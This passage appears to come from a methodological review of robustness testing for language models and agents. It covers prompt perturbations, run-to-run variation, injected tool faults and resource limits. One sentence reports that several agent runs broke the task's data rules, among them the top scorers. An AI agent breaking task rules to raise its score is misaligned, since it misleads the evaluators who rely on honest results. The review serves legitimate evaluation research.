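The broadest recent sweep comes from Meta, where Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 kinds of perturbation to existing benchmarks. They fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, deleted minor words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
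- Added text: a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- Paraphrases: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewrite, all written by GPT-4o

A change counted as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question remained answerable. Another language model checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes and found five that did not meet this standard. Its judgments matched those of human experts 94% of the time.

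Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. This table gives each model's average score on the original prompts, and how many percentage points it lost under the worst perturbation in each group:

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
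| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | None |

Each score is for the single wording that gave the lowest result. Each wording was run once, so drops of a point or less may be due to chance. GPT-5's paraphrase result also varied widely between benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

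Every model lost between 6 and 10 points to word-level changes, but the default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is more than most users would make. The headline drop of about 21% is for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score halved after padding with quotation marks.

A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Most perturbations typically moved a few models by about one place. Their average rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91; with six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and two separate swaps give 0.89. Quotation marks and line breaks had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Quotation marks put Qwen3-4B ahead of the larger Qwen3-8B, by 68.5% to 62.0%.

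Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

If a model answers a question correctly under a fraction p of the wordings, the question contributes p(1 − p) to the second part. This contribution is zero for a question the model always gets right and 0.25 for one it gets right half the time. The second part made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits because each wording was run only once, so they include run-to-run noise as well as the effect of wording. The second part's share would also rise if the evaluator chose harsher perturbations.

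Asking Claude to reason before answering raised its accuracy but reduced the average loss from three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Scores fell much more on programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied the broken spacing into their programs, which then failed to run.

### Why prompts have no corners

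Paraphrases of a question can't be put in order from lowest to highest, as voltages can. An evaluator therefore can't test the two ends of a range and infer that every wording in between is safe.

Some perturbations do have a natural scale, such as the number of typos. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to prompts for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy mostly fell steadily, so a prompt full of typos could serve as a rough corner for prompts with fewer. Accuracy fluctuated as they added spaces or line breaks, so padding did not meet the one-direction condition that lets chip corners bound the points between them.

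When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45 points, far more than any single perturbation did. The order of the two changes also mattered. Adding typos and then padding can produce a different prompt from padding first, whereas a chip at low voltage and high temperature is at the same corner whichever condition the designer sets first.

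The worst perturbation also differs between models. It was typos for GPT-5, runs of extra spaces for Claude and quotation marks for Qwen3-8B. Adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly 15 points but barely lowered Qwen3-8B's. A foundry can give all its customers the same slow corner, but a list of wordings that lower one model's score may be of little use for testing another.

### The 2024 study of worst prompts

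Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, had already argued that evaluators should report the worst case over paraphrases. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of a varied set of user requests, then corrected the paraphrases by hand. Another model estimated the probability that each answer was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo, so 50% meant equal quality.

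Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2% on the original requests and 29.2% on average over all 11 wordings. Its score was 9.4% when only the worst wording of each request counted, and 54.9% when only the best did. Across all seven models tested, including ChatGPT, worst-wording scores ranged from 4.2% to 9.4%. Larger models had better averages, but their scores did not consistently vary less between wordings.

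These worst scores depend on the number of wordings. Cao and colleagues recalculated the results for Llama-2-70B-chat with smaller sets:

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 29.2% | 21.0% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Best | 29.2% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 54.1% | 54.9% |

Ten paraphrases were judged to be enough because the scores had begun to level off. But the worst score was still falling by about half a point with each added paraphrase, so testing more of them could turn up a score below 9.4%, the worst found.

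Cao and colleagues then tried to predict which wording would be worst. They tried using the probability the model assigned to each prompt's text, and a small network trained on the model's internal activations, but neither worked. They also asked models to choose between their own best and worst wordings. Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly 59% of the time, and the other three models scored about 51% or lower. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models can write variations of a prompt but cannot predict which will work best.

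Different models usually had different worst wordings. The same wording was worst for all three Llama models in only 2% of cases, and for both Gemma models in 13%. If each model's worst wording were random, these figures would be about 0.8% and 9%. Cao and colleagues also measured how well the models' full rankings of the wordings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The seven models averaged 0.24, while seven random rankings would average about 0.14.

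Cao and colleagues interpret agreement this close to chance as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses. It could also mean that noise in the answers or the judging often determines which wording scores lowest, and no property of a wording can predict those results. Rerunning the worst and best wordings would show how much of the 45-point gap is stable.

One remedy was to combine the model's next-token probabilities over all 11 wordings, so that it gave a single answer to all of them. This raised Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score to 31.4%, slightly above its old average, but took several times as much computation. It also lowered the average for the 13-billion-parameter version from 24.0% to 17.3%.

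### What newer models show

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used questions with definite answers, which removes some of the noise in judging quality. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks with random sampling turned off. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five points. Accuracy was much lower in the worst case, where a question counted as correct only if the model answered every wording correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording, 89.7% on average and 70.0% in the worst case.

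Reasoning before answering helped on some benchmarks more than others. These are results for Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Original, no reasoning | All wordings, no reasoning | Original, with reasoning | All wordings, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.2% | 67.9% | 95.4% | 71.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 92.5% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.2% | 44.1% | 81.8% | 69.8% |

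It is odd that the model is less reliable on school mathematics than on harder problems, and faulty paraphrases may be the reason. When human annotators checked a sample from GSM8K, they agreed with the software that the paraphrase asked the same thing in only 92.4% of cases. Each question had about 8.4 paraphrases. If the faults fell at random,

1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 49%

of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase, and a single one can make a perfect model fail the question.

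The scores fit this explanation. Ten of the tested setups scored at least 94% on the original GSM8K questions. These ten lost between 4.3 and 5.6 points on average, and their per-question worst-case scores were all between 66% and 75%. A shared set of faulty questions would lower all the models' scores by a similar amount, whereas separate weaknesses would probably have spread the scores out more.

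When Faghih and colleagues repeated the test with stricter checks, human agreement rose to about 97.7%, and they still found a substantial gap between the best and worst wordings. Even then, by the same calculation, 10% to 16% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Measuring the worst case for each question requires a much lower rate of faulty paraphrases than measuring the average.

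Evidence on other recent models is thinner. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored memories about a user, paraphrased 50 samples. The failure rate on one of its tests went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is a difference of four samples for Gemini. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether four open-weight models held their position or gave in when a user challenged them, and found only moderate agreement between three phrasings of the same challenge.

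### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

Rewording a prompt can change the form of a model's answer. If the marking software doesn't recognise the new form, the score falls even though the answer is still correct. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such marking errors explain much of the reported sensitivity to prompts.

The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options instead of reading a written answer. The flexible method had the model write an answer and asked another language model whether that answer matched the correct one.

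Under rigid marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under flexible marking the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so accuracy cannot have been more than two points below the mean on any of the 12 templates. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 under rigid marking to 0.92 under flexible marking.

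Other work has found similar faults. *PlotPick* (2026) initially reported that a detailed prompt improved how well a model read charts by 1 to 3 points, but the gain disappeared after a correction to the scoring. In the cybersecurity audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, four of ten models misread a placeholder in one template. Two returned mostly empty answers, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. One extraction rule took the first option letter in an explanation as the answer, which left a 48-point gap between one model and its peers.

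Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates matter little. The other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, 48% did. Flexible marking therefore removes most of the variation in a model's overall score but leaves a good deal on individual questions. Some of that may be noise, since a borderline answer can change for many reasons.

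Brittlebench is less exposed to this objection than the older tests, because its models write out an answer. But the software reads only what appears inside a required answer tag, so a correct answer outside the tag scores nothing. Two results suggest that this matters:

- With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing would have given it 20% to 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no readable answer.
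- Qwen3-32B scored 65.1% on the original GSM8K questions in Brittlebench and 94.2% in the test by Faghih and colleagues. A gap of 29 points before any perturbation points to a difference in prompting or scoring. Padding then reduced the Brittlebench score to 20.5%.

The padding results therefore probably overstate how often the open-weight models lose the ability to answer. Extraction failure rates can vary widely between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the extraction rule failed on 47.4% of answers from a small Llama 3 model on one benchmark and 1.3% of answers from a larger Gemma 3 model.

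The losses from typos are harder to dismiss. They were similar for strong and weak models, and Claude lost 4.3 points to typos but less than 2 to padding. The small effect of paraphrases on most models matches what Hua and colleagues found. Regrading the saved Brittlebench answers with a flexible judge would show how much of each drop is real.

Whether an answer that can't be parsed should count as a failure depends on the specification. A person would find an answer that is missing its tag, but a program might not. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) records the share of wrongly formatted responses separately from the errors. The judge model that grades the responses also needs to be checked. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies the judge's prompt and the model's prompt in separate tests, so that a change in the judge's grading is not mistaken for a change in the model being tested.

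### From tested wordings to untested ones

Wordings have no corners, but random sampling still supports a limited inference. Suppose an evaluator draws n wordings at random from those that users write, and a user then sends another from the same source. Each of the n + 1 wordings is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new one is worse than all those tested is at most

1/(n + 1).

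After 20 wordings, the chance that the next one scores worse than all of them is at most about 4.8%. Like other Monte Carlo results, this limit needs no assumption about how the model responds, but it covers only how often a worse wording turns up, not how much worse it can be. For Llama-2-70B-chat, adding an eleventh wording lowered the average worst score by 0.55 points. The eleventh wording would have been a new worst in at most about one in 11 cases, so in those cases it must have lowered the worst score by an average of at least 6 points.

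The third premise therefore holds in a weaker form for wordings than for voltage. A designer can show that no voltage in the range is worse than the two extremes, but an evaluator can show only that worse wordings are uncommon.

Even this weaker inference requires a random sample of real wordings, and these studies mostly used paraphrases written by language models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases may make questions easier, because they standardise the language or because models prefer text that a model wrote. Results from twenty GPT-4o paraphrases support an inference about other GPT-4o paraphrases, but an inference about users would require a sample of their actual requests.

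## AI agents under repeated runs, tool faults and changed surroundings

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a response that may call a tool, and the response and any tool output are added to the input the model reads before it responds again. An evaluator also has more conditions to vary, including the tools, the data they return and the computer the agent runs on.

### How small changes compound

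Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any error makes it fail, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the agent finishes the task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). If a change in conditions lowers the rate to 98% per step, it finishes only 36% of the time. A drop of one percentage point per step therefore lowers the success rate on the whole task by about 24 points.

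Real agents can notice and repair some errors. If a step goes wrong with probability q and the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of finishing n steps is

(1 − q(1 − r))^n.

The agent finishes 82% of its 50-step tasks if errors occur in 2% of steps and it repairs 80% of them. Repair seems to be common. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) studied agents that operate ServiceNow, a business software system, and found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks. A single failed call usually did not decide the outcome.

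An early difference between runs can affect the result even if it isn't an error. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. It used two scaffolds (the programs that run the model in a loop and give it tools) and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 setups ten times. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions. The gap between the highest and lowest of a setup's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across setups. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and it lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

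Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three attempts, which looks more like a fixed weakness than bad luck.

Variation between identical runs makes agents hard to rank. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six agent-model pairings improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than between the pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and they estimate that a reliable ranking would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the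 highest scores. A specification for an agent therefore has to cover both the result and how the agent reached it.

### Success on every run

A company that uses an agent for the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. For a task with success probability p and independent runs,

pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes eight runs without a failure only 0.9^8 ≈ 43% of the time. To reach 90% over eight runs, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of single runs. This applies the idea of the per-question worst case for rewordings to identical repeats.

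Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. An airline whose agent handles refunds needs pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, because each customer gets only one attempt.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task m times, with m at least as large as k, and counts the successes c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

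C(c, k)/C(m, k)

With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 126/252 = 50%, because half of the possible groups of five runs include the failed one. The evaluator then averages the per-task results.

### When runs are not independent

The 43% figure applies to a single task, or to a set of tasks that are all equally hard for the agent. The same 90% average can come from very different patterns of failure:

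| Pattern of failure | Average success | All eight runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

If runs are independent within each task, raising the average single-run success rate to the power k gives the lowest possible value of pass^k, and the true value can be far higher. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model succeeded on 63.5% of single runs. That rate to the fifth power is 10%, but the measured figure for five successes in a row was 49.1%. A weaker setup succeeded on 34.4% of single runs, which would give 0.5% for five in a row, but the measured figure was 15.5%. In both cases, success was concentrated in particular tasks.

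Runs of the same task can also fail together because of something outside the agent. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the booking service it relies on is down one day in ten. The chance that eight runs all succeed is 43% if they take place on different days and 90% if they take place on the same day. An evaluator who does all the testing on a day when the service is up will record a perfect score. An outage resembles global variation in a chip, whereas independent errors are more like mismatch.

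*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports that pass rates at Anthropic seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. Anthropic has not measured the effect formally, but Segato recommends testing at several times and on several days to guard against it.

### Do agents repeat the same tool calls?

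An agent can complete the same task through different steps on different runs, which makes it harder to audit. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models attempt 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so they added no variation.

Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls in each pair of runs using

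similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other)/(length of the longer sequence).

Suppose one run searches the email, looks up the sender and schedules a meeting, and another skips the lookup. The runs differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The average similarity over all tasks and models was 0.87. The details that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with a score of 0.69 on a similar scale and 0.52 for deliberately vague requests.

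Combinations of model and task with a similarity score of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Variation in the details did not predict failure, probably because much of it was harmless, such as "alice" instead of "Alice". Yagubyan suggests using the similarity score to monitor reliability without knowing the right answers. But the marking scheme creates part of the link between similarity and correctness, because it required the agent to call certain tools. A run that skipped one would usually score lower on both measures.

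Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences began in the first two steps. This is weak evidence about long tasks, because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls.

The order of calls looks less stable on longer tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied much more in the order. They also score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails. If a share p of the runs of a task succeed, the task scores

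(2p − 1)².

Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so readers need to consider the score alongside accuracy. An agent that succeeds at random half the time still averages 0.2 over five runs, because some sets of five are lopsided by chance. Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

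### Three ways to disturb an agent

Repeating a task shows how much an agent varies when nothing has changed on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues also disturbed their agents deliberately, as did Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, and Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*. Their designs differ in ways that affect what the scores mean:

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Gupta | Xu and colleagues |
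|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Tasks | 165 research questions, 26 airline service requests | 20 in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping | 25 in banking, consulting and law, 25 across software applications |
| Runs of each unchanged task | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| What changes | Tool faults, data formats, wording | Wording, tool faults | The request, written procedures, earlier context, tool descriptions |
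| Several changes at once? | No | Yes | No |
| Main score | Accuracy as a fraction of the undisturbed accuracy, capped at 1 | Success on both runs | Percentage of the undisturbed score lost |

Because of the cap in the first column, a lucky improvement counts as 1 but an unlucky drop counts in full, so even a perfectly robust agent would average slightly below 1. Rabanser and colleagues average the three fractions. An agent with 1.0 for faults, 1.0 for formats and 0.7 for wording would get 0.9 overall, whereas a chip designer would report the lowest score, 0.7.

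### Faults that announce themselves

Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. Timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and network failures made up 90% of the faults, and truncated, garbled or empty responses made up the rest. Most models scored close to 1 on the airline tasks and nearly as well on the research questions, which the researchers interpret as graceful handling of technical failures.

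The test was milder than the 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. (The accompanying text describes the agent as doing the retrying.) A fault therefore reaches the agent only

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%

of the time, or in about 2.1% of all calls. An agent that makes five calls per task would meet a fault in about one task in ten. Even if it failed all of those tasks, it would keep about 90% of its accuracy, so a score near the ceiling is weak evidence that it can recover.

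Gupta's agents had no such help. With faults in about 17.5% of tool calls, the simpler of the two agent designs recovered from 38 of 47 errors. The other design, which also reviews its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. A separate experiment compared types of fault, with 80 runs of each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with truncated data and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but this rests on a difference of only three or four runs.

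### The nearest thing to a corner sweep

ReliabilityBench is the closest published relative of a corner sweep because it combines its conditions. Gupta defines a reliability surface

R(k, ε, λ),

which is the average pass^k when rewording has strength ε and tool faults have intensity λ. The experiment used three strengths of rewording and two fault levels, with every combination tested. At the harshest point, agents faced paraphrased requests with irrelevant details and mid-task corrections while their tools were also failing.

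Raising k in the formula only makes the pass rule stricter, so k is not an operating condition. The repeated runs are more like the random mismatch samples that designers draw at each fixed corner, although designers draw far more than two.

Gupta reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording and 88.1% with the strongest rewording, and gives 84.0% for the strongest rewording combined with faults. The first two figures match 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, the number of runs at each wording strength when both fault levels are pooled. The 96.9% is therefore an average over runs with and without faults, although the plot of the surface labels it as the fault-free score for succeeding twice. The drop from rewording is probably real, but all the runs come from 20 tasks, and these figures don't show whether faults and rewording together do more harm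 than the sum of their separate effects.

The axes also differ from voltage and temperature. A rewording strength of 0.2 is only a label for a set of edits in this benchmark, and another benchmark could use the same number for a much harsher set.

### New formats and new wording

To test changed surroundings, Rabanser and colleagues change the format of the data but not its content. In the airline tasks, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the reply has an extra layer of formatting around it. Most models again scored near the maximum. These changes are fairly mild, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the test doesn't cover redesigned databases or new versions of a tool.

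Rewording the requests separated the models more clearly. GPT-4o rewrote each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. Most leading models did almost as well as before on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on the research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to only a few valid tool calls, however the agent reads it. In an open web search, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to different pages, and each later step builds on what it found there.

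The two tests overlap. For the research questions, the format test also edits the question itself, for example by changing capitalization and adding "please" and "thank you", so part of its score measures sensitivity to wording.

### Missing and misleading information

Xu and colleagues alter four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. They alter each in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error, which gives 12 families of change. A language model writes each change, and another checks that the task can still be solved.

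In one banking task, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer's shares traded at 17.1 times earnings, the purchase price was 4.5 times earnings, and the target company earned $466 million, so the answer was

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million.

The change deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million.

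All ten models lost performance on both sets of tasks. The average score fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on the professional tasks and from 25.0% to 18.4% on the software tasks. Undisturbed scores were a poor guide to the losses:

| Model | Professional tasks, undisturbed | Disturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5% | 80.6% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 80.3% | 4.4% |
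| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0% | 54.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0% | 36.4% | 43.1% |

These losses are not directly comparable with those in the other two studies. When information is missing, the agent may have to ask the user for it, which changes the correct behaviour but not the correct answer. This goes beyond the harmless changes that count as perturbations elsewhere. Xu and colleagues also ran each undisturbed task only once, and on the software tasks one lucky or unlucky run shifts a model's baseline by four points.

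Xu and colleagues conclude that what an evaluator disturbs matters more than how. Their main evidence is the extent to which different families of disturbances harm the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 across 75 combinations of model and task for two families that disturbed the same target, 0.37 for two that shared only the type of change, and 0.39 for two that shared neither. The difference between the first two figures is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15, so the support is weak. A correlation of 0.45 is also too low to justify testing one kind of change to the request and skipping the other two.

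The most harmful target to change depends on the task, just as the worst condition for a chip depends on its job. Among the five models with detailed results, changes to the written procedures did the most damage on the professional tasks, and changes to the user's request did the most on the software tasks.

Errors that produce no warning may be the hardest for agents to handle. Hunyuan-3-High succeeded in four fewer of 19 tests when a tool had a false description, and in one fewer of 19 when a tool was removed. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent soon notices a missing tool, whereas a tool with a false description still runs normally. They also reviewed 30 tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed when undisturbed but failed when disturbed. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often noticing a problem leads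 to success. Some of the 30 failures may also be ordinary variation between runs, since each task had only one undisturbed run.

Success rates don't measure the extra work an agent does to handle a disturbance. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a disturbance, it used 73% more tokens on average, although the median hardly changed. A few runs with long loops accounted for most of the increase.

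### Memory, processors and time limits

An agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it uses. Segato tested this at Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. He kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same across six resource settings. In the strictest setting, the system stopped a program as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory.

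| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

Scores were 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under strict enforcement. Most of the gain came after the crashes had largely stopped. Tripling the resources allowed under the strict setting changed scores by no more than chance would. Removing the limit then cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised scores by nearly 4, because the agent could use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages. With little memory, the installation crashed before they had started on the problem, but an agent that wrote the mathematics from scratch could still succeed.

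A second experiment ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but five times the baseline amount added only 1.54 points. Segato advises scepticism about differences below 3 points unless both agents ran with the same documented resources.

Memory is the condition tested on agents that most resembles a supply voltage. It has a numerical scale and a lower limit that the operator chooses, and more of it generally helps. An evaluator can therefore test an agent with the least memory the operator will provide and have some reason to expect better results with more.

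For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to find resource settings generous enough not to affect scores, and they gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Anyone who changes the resources now has to run the benchmark again. These settings make comparisons between models fairer, but an operator with small machines would learn more from a test with limited resources.

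### Measured conditions and guesses

Most of the conditions in these agent tests have a weaker basis than a foundry's measurements:

| Condition | Basis for the values tested |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Evaluators measure it by repeating the task |
| Memory, processors and time limits | Operators choose them and can look them up |
| Rate and mix of tool faults | Experimenters chose them, though operators could log the real ones |
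| Renamed fields and new formats | Experimenters invented them, though software release notes record real examples |
| Missing or misleading information | A language model wrote it, and nobody knows how often each kind occurs |

Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Gupta cites measurements for their fault rates. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, reports some observed rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 4 failed calls out of 1,170, or 0.34%, and a GPT-5.4 model had 24 out of 743, or 3.2%. Those failures may include bad requests by the agents, and a benchmark's tools may be more or less reliable than real ones.

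The choice of rate matters a great deal. Take an agent that makes 20 calls per task and recovers from 81% of faults, as Gupta's simpler design did, and assume that any other fault ruins the task. The repair formula then gives these losses:

| Share of calls that fail | Where the rate comes from | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | EmailBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| 2.1% | Rabanser and colleagues, after automatic retries | 8% |
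| 3.2% | EmailBench, GPT-5.4 model | 12% |
| 17.5% | Gupta | 49% |

Gupta advises companies to expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That could be right for some tools, but the size of the drop depends on fault rates that Gupta chose. The high-fault setting works better as a deliberately harsh corner than as a forecast.

Both fault tests also inject faults into individual calls, each independently of the others. Real services tend to fail for minutes or hours at a time, and every retry during that period fails too. An agent that copes well with scattered errors may do badly in an outage, when the right response is to stop and report the problem.

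Classical reliability engineering assumes a known pattern of demand and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have neither, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. This weakens both the first and second premises for borrowing the chip methods. The problem is smaller for a company that gives its agent a dozen fixed tools, because the company can log how often each tool fails, for how long and in what way, and inject faults at those rates.

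## Estimating language-model failures too rare to observe directly

If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, a company that handles a million requests a day will have about ten failures a day. As with chips, estimating the failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 failures, so an evaluator who tests random requests needs about 10 million runs.

Chip designers avoid most of this computation with importance sampling, and four papers try similar shortcuts on language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which questions a model tends to get wrong and asks those more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong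 and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test to a large deployment. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares searching for inputs that make the model fail with extrapolating from the model's internal workings.

They measure different things:

| | What varies | What counts as a failure | What the evaluator needs |
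|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Numbers and names in a question | The majority of repeated answers is wrong | The model's answers |
| Angell and colleagues | The response to one fixed request | A judge model labels the response harmful | The model's weights |
| Jones and colleagues | The request, and the response to it | The response shows a chosen behaviour | Token probabilities or many repeated answers |
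| Wu and Hilton | The input text, with temperature at 0 | The model picks one particular next token | The model's weights |

The second premise, that evaluators can measure likelihoods, holds better for responses than for requests. Evaluators can calculate the exact chance of any response to a fixed request from the model's token probabilities, whereas a foundry doesn't have exact probabilities for variations in its transistors. Evaluators have to estimate the likelihood of each request from usage logs or assume it.

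### Learning which questions fail

A parameterised question template is a question with blanks in it and a formula for the answer. In one of the nine that Kim and colleagues built from GSM8K, a farmer has x hectares of fruit with k fruits per hectare and can harvest every n months. The model has to say how many fruits the farmer can harvest in a year, which is

x × k × 12/n.

The template produces 81,000 questions from nine values for x, 60 for k, five for n and a choice of names, fruits and units. It satisfies the first premise because the evaluator wrote the list of conditions, but it satisfies the second only by assumption, since Kim and colleagues treat every combination as equally likely.

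They tested three small models. Each model answered a question several times and the majority answer counted, which removed occasional slips and left the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. In some templates, a single value accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Value in the question | Share of failures | Share of questions |
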